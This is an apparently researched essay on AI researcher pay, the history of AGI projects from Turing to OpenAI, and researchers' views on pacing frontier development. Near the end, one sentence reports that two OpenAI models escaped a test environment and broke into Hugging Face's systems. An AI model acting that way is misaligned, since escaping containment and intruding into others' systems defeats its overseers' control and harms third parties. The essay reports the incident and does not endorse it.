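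Reports about individuals are much less reliable. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on his brother's podcast that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff, with signing bonuses of $100 million (Abdullahi, 2025, *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*). Many publications then repeated his claim as fact, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler complained.

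Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" by implying that everyone got such an offer, according to Shibu, in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, called the claim that he was getting $100 million "fake news", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). But Bosworth said Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total compensation, rather than as a signing bonus, according to Wired's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also confirmed the offers were real, according to 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Meta probably did offer a few people $100 million in total, but there is no good evidence that anyone got it as a signing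 bonus.

Larger figures have appeared since. Bloomberg reported that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led development of Apple's main AI models, $200 million over several years. According to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's offer to Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have reached $1.5 billion over six years if all the bonuses and stock paid out in full. According to Gizmodo, a Meta spokesman called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch left within a year, so he can't have collected most of a six-year package.

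Big companies also recruit by paying to license a start-up's technology and hiring its founders. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in such a deal with Character.AI, which brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind almost all language models. He left again in June 2026 for OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). Much of the money in these deals goes to the start-up's investors, so the size of a deal is a poor guide to anyone's pay.

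Most of the Chinese figures come from recruiters and staff who spoke to the technology news outlet 36Kr for the article on 华尔街见闻. These sources say the number of people falls sharply at higher levels of skill.

| Group in China, 2026 | Pay | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The very top researchers | 100 million yuan a year or more ($14 million) | A few per company |
| Widely known senior people | Over 10 million yuan a year ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
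| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more ($700,000) | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($280,000 to $420,000) | The largest group |

Other sources suggest the second level is spreading. ChinaTechNews reports that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot now routinely get at least 10 million yuan, and that offers below 20 million no longer tempt senior DeepSeek researchers. Junior staff at DeepSeek earn far less, around $100,000 to $200,000 a year by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

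### Why a small advantage can earn a fortune

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn vastly more than others who are almost as good. Part of his answer was that quantity is a poor substitute for quality, so ten mediocre concerts don't make up for missing a superb one. He also pointed out that a recording or broadcast lets a performer reach millions of people with little more effort than it takes to reach a hundred. When both conditions hold, a slightly better performer can take a very large share of the market, and pay rises much faster than talent.

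An AI researcher's audience is the compute budget. A better training method costs about the same to think up whether the company applies it to ten chips or a hundred thousand. If a researcher saves a share *s* of a budget *B*, the saving is *s* × *B*. A 1 percent saving on a $1 billion training budget is worth $10 million:

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

That is the most the company should pay if the alternative is to hire nobody, but usually it could hire someone else. If the next-best candidate would save 0.8 percent, the better one is worth only $2 million more. On a training budget of $10 million, the same difference in skill would be worth $20,000. Researchers' pay can therefore rise a hundredfold because budgets have grown, even if nobody's ability has changed.

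Larger offers require larger savings or budgets to justify them. A package of $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year, or 2.5 percent of a $1 billion annual budget. The reported $1.5 billion for Tulloch would come to $250 million a year, which is 25 percent of that budget but 2.5 percent of a $10 billion one. Wei argues similarly that in China, 100 million yuan a year is "not expensive" for a top person, because training a model can cost tens of billions of yuan and a more efficient team may decide whether it succeeds.

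These sums are sound only if an employer can judge what a person will contribute, which is difficult when hundreds of people work on a model. When several employers bid based on guesses, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated the most. Under Rosen's theory, even a small gap in skill can produce a large gap in pay, so we can't infer from high pay how much researchers differ in skill.

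### How unequal are researchers?

Scientists' output has long been very uneven. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors who publish *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred people with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that a scientist's output depends on the product of several abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it well, recognising a useful result and writing it up. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each of eight such tasks would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

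Citations are just as unevenly distributed among AI researchers. OpenAI's o1 report lists authors who had 4,403 citations on average, thirteen times the median, because a few famous people pulled up the average. DeepSeek's credits also suggest a small core, since it named 18 of the 194 people behind R1 as core contributors.

None of this evidence measures talent directly, because successful scientists attract better students and more money, which help them publish even more. The effect is probably stronger in AI, where a researcher with 10,000 chips can test ideas that an equally clever colleague with 100 cannot. Nobody outside the companies can see who contributed what to a frontier model, and many important contributors publish little.

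Mertens and colleagues compared companies and models, not people. By their estimate, the most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. That figure probably overstates some companies' efficiency, because a model that learns from a stronger model's outputs benefits from compute that the estimate leaves out. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date and compute, they found that a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If teams that share an employer and much of its know-how can get such different results, a company's success is weak evidence that its staff are unusually gifted.

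### Paying to keep people from rivals

Companies may also pay a researcher to keep them from a competitor. According to IT之家, Laszlo Bock, Google's former head of personnel, thinks a top AI researcher could be worth $100 million, partly for their work and partly because rivals couldn't hire them. 宁 goes further and argues that buyers set the price by how much they would lose if a rival hired the person.

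Suppose a researcher would save a company $10 million, but would cost it $30 million in lost business by joining a competitor. The company should then be willing to pay up to $40 million, and $30 million of that would be for keeping the researcher away from the competitor. An outsider who saw only the salary would greatly overestimate the value of the researcher's work.

This defensive motive covers only the loss a company would suffer if the person worked elsewhere. The cost of failed training runs shouldn't count as part of it, because someone who prevents a $50 million failure has done $50 million worth of useful work.

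The clearest evidence that companies value taking researchers away from rivals comes from an article on 华尔街见闻. An employee of a large Chinese technology company told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important model researchers and was trying to lure all of them away. If they wouldn't join, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors. A company gains little of a researcher's work by helping them start a business, so it must value the damage to its rival. This is one anonymous account, though, and it doesn't show how much of anyone's salary comes from the same motive.

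Comparing offers to equally skilled people in different jobs would help show whether companies pay for the work or to hurt rivals. A researcher at a close rival should be offered much more than one at a university or a weak competitor if the aim is to hurt rivals, but about the same if companies are paying for the work. Pang's reported $200 million fits paying for the work better, because Apple was not among the leaders in frontier models. But a premium for a close rival's staff could also reflect the recipes they bring with them. If it does, the premium should be smaller for people who left the rival longer ago, because their knowledge goes out of date.

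It would also help to know what recruits do after they arrive. A company that wants their work will give them chips and important problems, while one that mainly wants to weaken a rival can leave them idle. Companies have the contracts and the records of who used which chips, but don't publish them.

China may soon provide a rougher test. Wei expects at most seven or eight companies there to be developing leading models in 2027. Top pay should keep rising as long as the remaining companies spend more on training, if it follows the size of training budgets, but it should fall if it depends mainly on how many companies are bidding.

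## Who wanted to build it before the large companies did?

Companies only recently began competing for AI researchers with very large pay offers. For most of AI's history, few employers would pay anyone to build a machine with general intelligence, and the people who openly tried were seldom the field's most accomplished researchers. This changed between about 2010 and 2022.

### Early guesses at the labour

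The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made one of the first estimates of how many people the job would take. He wanted a computer to play the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and he guessed that it would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits (ones and zeros). Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could finish in fifty years:

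60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion

This assumes that nobody has to throw work away, as Turing pointed out. It also assumes that computers were already fast enough and would soon have enough memory, so the difficulty lay mainly in programming.

Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simple program, like a child's mind, teaching it, and then trying other versions to see which learned best. Developers now do something closer to this. At Turing's pace, sixty people would need about 270,000 years to write out the 375 billion parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model, at 16 binary digits each.

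Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people for two months. That is less than two years of one person's work, compared with Turing's 3,000, but Turing was estimating the labour for a finished program. The Dartmouth group promised only a "significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

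The group based its plan on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It conceded that computers might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines. Both estimates therefore treated programming skill as scarcer than computing power.

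McCarthy's own estimates grew less hopeful. In 1963 he founded an AI project at Stanford, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to a history cited by Open Philanthropy (2016). By 1978 he was saying that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects (Guillén Torres, *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*). He was presumably half joking. But unlike Turing, who thought that enough competent programmers could do the job, he now thought it needed a few discoveries of the kind that only great scientists make.

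### Why capable researchers kept away

By 2006, even ardent supporters of the quest for human-level intelligence admitted that it had so far been a total failure, according to Skeptic magazine. That year, the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth asked participants how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 who answered, 41 percent said never and another 41 percent said more than fifty years.

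Researchers also had careers to protect. Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since its early decades, complained that concern for "respectability" had pushed colleagues away from human-level intelligence and towards tools that merely assist people. The programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces the passage on his website. McCarthy argued in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people would always do part of the work.

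Few of these researchers had lost interest in the original goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most people into the field during its first sixty years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050 among the most cited AI researchers and 2040 among people who had attended a conference on AGI. Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question. Still, the two groups differed much less in their forecasts than in what they chose to work on. A good scientist who expects success to take forty years has little reason to build a career on it now.

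The people who worked directly on advanced AI formed a small community with its own society, journal and conferences. Only 111 people attended its meeting in Oxford in December 2012, including those at a companion event on risks. Some members had their own money. One was Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, who founded a company in 2005 to build intelligent machines based on a theory of the brain.

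### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in the blog post *Above-Average AI Scientists* that the people then trying to build AGI lacked the ability to do it. He knew this community well, having co-founded the Singularity Institute, which worked on Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI that is reliably good for people.

Yudkowsky began by noting that nobody has to pass a test to start an AGI project. At an early conference, he had lunch with a man who led a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky and a great deal of computing power, but he turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could understand minds well enough to build one and still reject evolution. He called this an extreme case, but he thought that many others in the field held beliefs about spirits or psychic powers that were just as hard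 to reconcile with the work.

His next premise was that people at AGI conferences were typically a level above those at ordinary AI conferences in ability, but well below the leading names in mainstream AI, such as McCarthy and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He allowed for exceptions, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He based this on his own conversations and his impressions of people's websites, and admitted that only someone able enough to see the difference can make such comparisons.

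Yudkowsky explained the gap by who chose to enter the field. In the 1950s, brilliant people worked on general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as good as Norvig knew what they could and couldn't do, and could win fame and money in mainstream AI instead, which left AGI to people who didn't grasp the difficulty.

No single project worried him much, so he didn't panic when another one promised general intelligence within five years. But he worried about the community as a whole, which he called a "mob", because its members could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks. Evolution had produced human intelligence by keeping lucky accidents, without understanding anything. A crowd of ordinary researchers might produce intelligence the same way, with about as little control over the result.

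He was describing only the field as it stood in 2008. If a breakthrough filled it with "Norvig-class minds", he wrote, nobody could assume that the newcomers would understand Friendly AI as poorly as the people they replaced. He didn't predict such a breakthrough or say what would cause one. But it would also remove his reason for ignoring five-year promises, which was the weakness of the people making them.

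### Objections from his readers

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the economist James Miller disputed the importance of exceptional people. He argued that most innovation comes from small improvements to existing products, and that fifty people just clever enough to get a master's degree in chemistry would contribute more to innovation than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He expected AGI to emerge from gradual improvements to services such as Google search, without requiring a precise theory of intelligence.

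Carl Shulman replied that a fiftyfold difference in productivity between the best and the barely competent would not be surprising in mathematics or in the design of new algorithms. He added that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants may well do better than six geniuses alone, but this doesn't mean that 2,000 passable programmers would do better than the four geniuses and their assistants.

Miller suggested settling the matter by asking whether Google would pay Yudkowsky fifty times what it paid its average engineer. Others answered that engineers often accept far less than they are worth, and that Einstein's work had little commercial value in the short term. Some researchers now earn multiples like that, but their pay also reflects the size of training budgets.

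Several readers doubted that Yudkowsky could judge anyone's ability over lunch. One, who signed as "Ben G" and was probably Ben Goertzel, a leader of the AGI community, argued that there are many kinds of intelligence and that Yudkowsky might recognise only the kind he shared. Since nobody knew how to build AGI, nobody knew which kind it would require. Yudkowsky answered that he was making only broad distinctions, and that people can't fake good mathematics in conversation. He also conceded the economist Robin Hanson's point, made the day before, that finding famous researchers impressive might show only that he judged people by the same cues as everyone else.

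The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered whether people who built systems might succeed at something, even if they failed to build AGI. Yudkowsky thought this set too low a standard, and said that people can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock. But failed attempts at general intelligence have often produced useful methods, which gives Aaronson's suggestion some support.

### Counting the projects

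Nobody had tried to list every AGI project when Yudkowsky wrote. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and listed 72 in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from the wider search, since it also raised the count for 2017 from 45 to 70.

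| Size of project | Approximate full-time staff | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

The smallest projects were hobbies that took up less than one person's working week. The 68 projects outside the largest staffing category would together have had fewer than 1,000 full-time people in 2020, even if each had been at the top of its size range. This limit is rough because Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered funding, publications and part-time staff when they assigned sizes. Some projects depended on one professor and ended when that person retired or took another job.

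The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic efforts in Switzerland to simulate brains, so DeepMind and OpenAI were the only large organisations trying to build general intelligence as a technology.

In their answers or public statements about why they wanted AGI, 38 projects mentioned benefits to humanity and 26 mentioned knowledge or intellectual achievement. Only three mentioned profit, though 45 were at least partly based in companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that more wanted money than said so. They also found 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. The term had once embarrassed serious researchers, but Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that some of these projects used it to attract attention.

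In hindsight, the survey missed important work because it excluded teams working on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these teams to examine one by one. Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, therefore didn't count as an AGI project, even though its researchers had helped invent the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw little change in the field between 2017 and 2020, the years in which the transformer made modern language models possible.

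### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Legg came from the AGI community. He had worked for Goertzel, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him, and written his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical project AIXI is on both lists of AGI projects. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. Peter Thiel, who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, was one of their first investors.

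The founders then recruited from mainstream machine learning. Volodymyr Mnih had studied under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and Koray Kavukcuoglu under Yann LeCun in New York. Hinton and LeCun had kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field ignored the approach. In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and five colleagues described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen images and the score, and outplayed a human expert at three. Google bought DeepMind the next month for a reported £400 million.

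By then Google was already paying heavily for people who could train neural networks. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Google paid $44 million for their three-person company, which had no product. Google wanted their skill at a method that worked, whatever they thought about AGI.

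After the sale, DeepMind could offer recruits Google's money and computers along with its original aim. The New York Times reported that its staff costs in 2016 were $138 million for about 400 people, an average of $345,000. These figures don't show how many of them would have joined for the aim alone.

### OpenAI and the language models

OpenAI is a better test, because it began as a non-profit and had to compete with Google and Facebook for staff. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others announced it in December 2015. Brockman had asked the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio who the best researchers were, then invited ten of his top choices to a winery in California. Metz reported in Wired that all but one joined, even though large companies offered some of them much more money.

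OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing, but he told the New York Times that he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. The promise to publish research openly also helped OpenAI recruit. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever told Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

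The early language models took few people to build. OpenAI's 2018 paper on GPT had four authors, and its 2019 paper on GPT-2 had six. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31, and the list for GPT-4 was about nine times as long. The first GPT paper had fewer authors than the Dartmouth group wanted for its summer project, though they could draw on sixty more years of research and had far better computers.

In January 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as its size, training data and training compute increased. A company could therefore estimate what it would gain from a larger model before paying for one. Researchers could join an effort likely to produce results within a year or two, instead of one that might take a whole career and fail. Some of the people behind this work left in 2021 to found Anthropic. By the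 time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a capable young researcher no longer had to give up respectability to work on general intelligence.

### Belief, money or results?

DeepMind and OpenAI existed because their founders believed in AGI and committed themselves to it before anyone could show that it was realistic. But plenty of people had believed in AGI for decades without attracting many leading researchers, so belief doesn't explain why that changed when it did.

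Money is a poor explanation for why OpenAI's first recruits joined, since they could have earned more by working on something else. It mattered more by 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By then, researchers who wanted to train the largest models had to join a company with enough chips, whatever they thought of its purpose.

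Technical results probably did the most to attract skilled people. Progress in the ImageNet contest, on Atari games and with language models persuaded investors as well as researchers who would have dismissed an AGI project in 2008. The evidence is mainly the order of events and the participants' later accounts. Those accounts may be biased, because people who became rich have an obvious reason to remember joining for the mission rather than the money.

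Yudkowsky was right that the typical AGI project of 2008 would not succeed. None of the long-running academic projects on the lists, such as Soar or NARS, produced a frontier model. He was also right to allow that a breakthrough might bring in stronger researchers. Norvig himself co-wrote an essay in 2023 arguing that AGI had already arrived.

Yudkowsky gave too little weight to exceptions such as Legg. A community that is unimpressive on average can still contain the few people who matter. Yudkowsky also helped bring about the change himself. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

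Miller's forecast has held up well, since the transformer came from people trying to improve translation at Google, and nobody needed a precise theory of intelligence to use it. The arrangement in Shulman's comparison, a few exceptional people with many capable assistants, has held up too, although neither man foresaw how much would depend on computers. Yudkowsky's picture of a crowd that shares its successes and accumulates tricks also fits the open research of the 2010s, except that the crowd included some of the best researchers in the field.

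In 2008 he complained that AGI researchers rushed to write code without first finding a theory that would let them control the result. Stronger researchers did the same, even when they took the danger seriously. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg said that AI worried him more than any other risk of the century. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped start OpenAI ten months later.

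## What do the people who could build it want now?

Most people who could build advanced AI seem to want to keep building it, and many of them also want governments to be able to slow everyone down. The mix of fear and ambition that Altman showed in 2015 is now common at frontier companies. The best evidence comes from interviews, a public statement and people's career choices. The large surveys of AI researchers are less useful because most respondents have probably never worked on a frontier model.

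### Surveys of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given a choice, 77 percent put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23 percent put AGI first.

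The 77 percent don't necessarily oppose AGI, since someone who hopes to see it within ten years could still think that safety comes first. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. But RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, so some of them may have wanted a halt.

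About 67 percent of the respondents were academics, and 19 percent, or roughly 90 people, worked in corporate research. AAAI doesn't say how many of those were at frontier companies. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 77 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

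O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Just over half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 3 percent named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their greatest worry, but the question allowed only one answer, so others may have ranked it second.

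About 980 of these respondents worked in industry or government, and the team didn't count frontier company staff separately. The survey also took place before the first reasoning models came out, and many researchers may have changed their minds since.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025). In that survey, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive. Bao and colleagues recruited scientists listed as corresponding authors on academic papers, so probably few were leads or contributors at frontier companies.

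Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked the most direct question: when should we build AGI? Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, two thirds of them academics. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and apparently 36 percent of them wanted rapid development. But Field's percentages are consistent with a group of only 14 people from industry, in which case 36 percent would be five people. Field doesn't say whether any of them worked at a frontier company.

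One older survey did include people from companies trying to build AGI. *New Survey* reports that GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, wrote to 92 experts at such companies, in universities and in civil society in 2023, and that 51 replied. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent of respondents thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But GovAI had chosen experts in safety and governance, so this is weak evidence about the people who train the models.

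### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies, four had previously been, and the other 14 worked in universities, other companies and non-profits. The 11 current and former frontier researchers were probably at least contributors, but the paper doesn't say whether any was a lead.

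Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared that AI systems would improve their own successors faster than people could understand or control the results. All those who worked at frontier companies took this possibility seriously and said that their colleagues discussed it regularly, with encouragement from managers.

Despite these worries, participants were split when interviewers asked about red lines, meaning thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher thought that any threshold set now would soon look silly and might do harm by banning useful progress. Another expected that it would be enormously difficult to check that everyone obeyed. Almost all the participants preferred rules that would force companies to disclose more about what they were doing.

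Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also found some participants through contacts in a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that no company or country could easily slow down while its rivals kept going.

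Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The researcher Andrew Trask compared slightly later numbers with staff counts from LinkedIn. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the comparison in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in his newsletter, thezvi.

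| Employer | Signatures, evening of 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. Most employees at every company had not signed, but some may never have seen the statement, and others may have wanted a stronger or weaker one.

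The senior signatories matter more than the total number because several are clearly leads, so the list is the best available evidence of what leads will publicly support. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had led the development of GPT-4. The list also includes many contributors, such as the head of OpenAI's pretraining systems, but some signatories had other kinds of jobs, including a recruiter, an account executive and a labour economist.

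The 70 people who added comments disagreed about a lot. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Danny Sawyer of Google feared an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

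OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees risked little by signing. Some may have signed because their bosses had. The timing probably helped too, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The day after the statement came out, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

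Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (as Yudkowsky's organisation is now called), thought the statement far too mild. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, he argued, someone would close it at once. The statement probably needed vague wording to attract so many signatures. A stronger statement in October 2025 had called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, but SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The comparison is rough, because the organisers of the July statement set out to recruit company employees and nine eventful months had passed between the two.

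There is much less evidence about what researchers in China want. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 8 percent of respondents who said which country they worked in were in China, and the questionnaire was in English. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that the country's AI companies don't think about taking over the world: "They just want to use AI to make some money." That is one person's impression of the companies, and their researchers may think differently.

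### Reasons for building it

Geoffrey Hinton has been unusually open about his motives for working on AI, and has given several. In 2015, after he predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he kept working on it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to the New Yorker. In 2025 he said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that he had also wanted to provide for a son with learning difficulties and could never have earned enough as an academic. Google's purchase of his company gave him the money he needed. In 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about AI, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work.

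Others emphasise the benefits. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed "Pacing the Frontier" but assured followers who wanted faster progress that they had the same goal of ending death and disease. People who expect benefits on that scale may think a long delay would cause many deaths, so they can fear both going too fast and stopping.

Colleagues matter too. Lucas Beyer and two other researchers moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, then about six months later, in June 2025, from OpenAI to Meta. People who work well together have a good reason to stay together, but all three also had attractive offers, so we can't tell how much of this was loyalty.

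Some people join because they think a careful builder is better than a careless one. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works there on how its models should behave, wrote when he joined in late 2025 that he saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He took the job hoping to improve the outcome. Carlsmith doesn't train models, but his case shows that working at a frontier company is poor evidence that someone is glad such companies exist.

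These explanations may be as biased as the recollections of people who joined DeepMind and OpenAI early, so choices that cost people money are more informative.

### Offers, resignations and moves

When Meta made its very large offers in 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said on Lenny's Podcast that his colleagues could easily turn them down. He said the best they could hope for at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity. Mann had an interest in saying so, and Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so staying was not much of a financial sacrifice.

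Turning down a job offer can be weak evidence of what someone wants. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch had turned down Meta, but he joined the company about two months later. And people who refused Meta and stayed at Anthropic or Thinking Machines Lab had only chosen whom to build advanced AI with.

Moves between companies show a similar pattern. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracted some of them. But the company was also growing faster from a smaller base, its products were popular with programmers, and its shares were rising.

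Jan Leike's move was more clearly about principle. He co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, and resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, and later signed "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week as Leike and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence safely.

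Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. By his account, refusing put at risk shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back such shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he worked on governance and forecasting, so we can infer little from it about what people who train models want.

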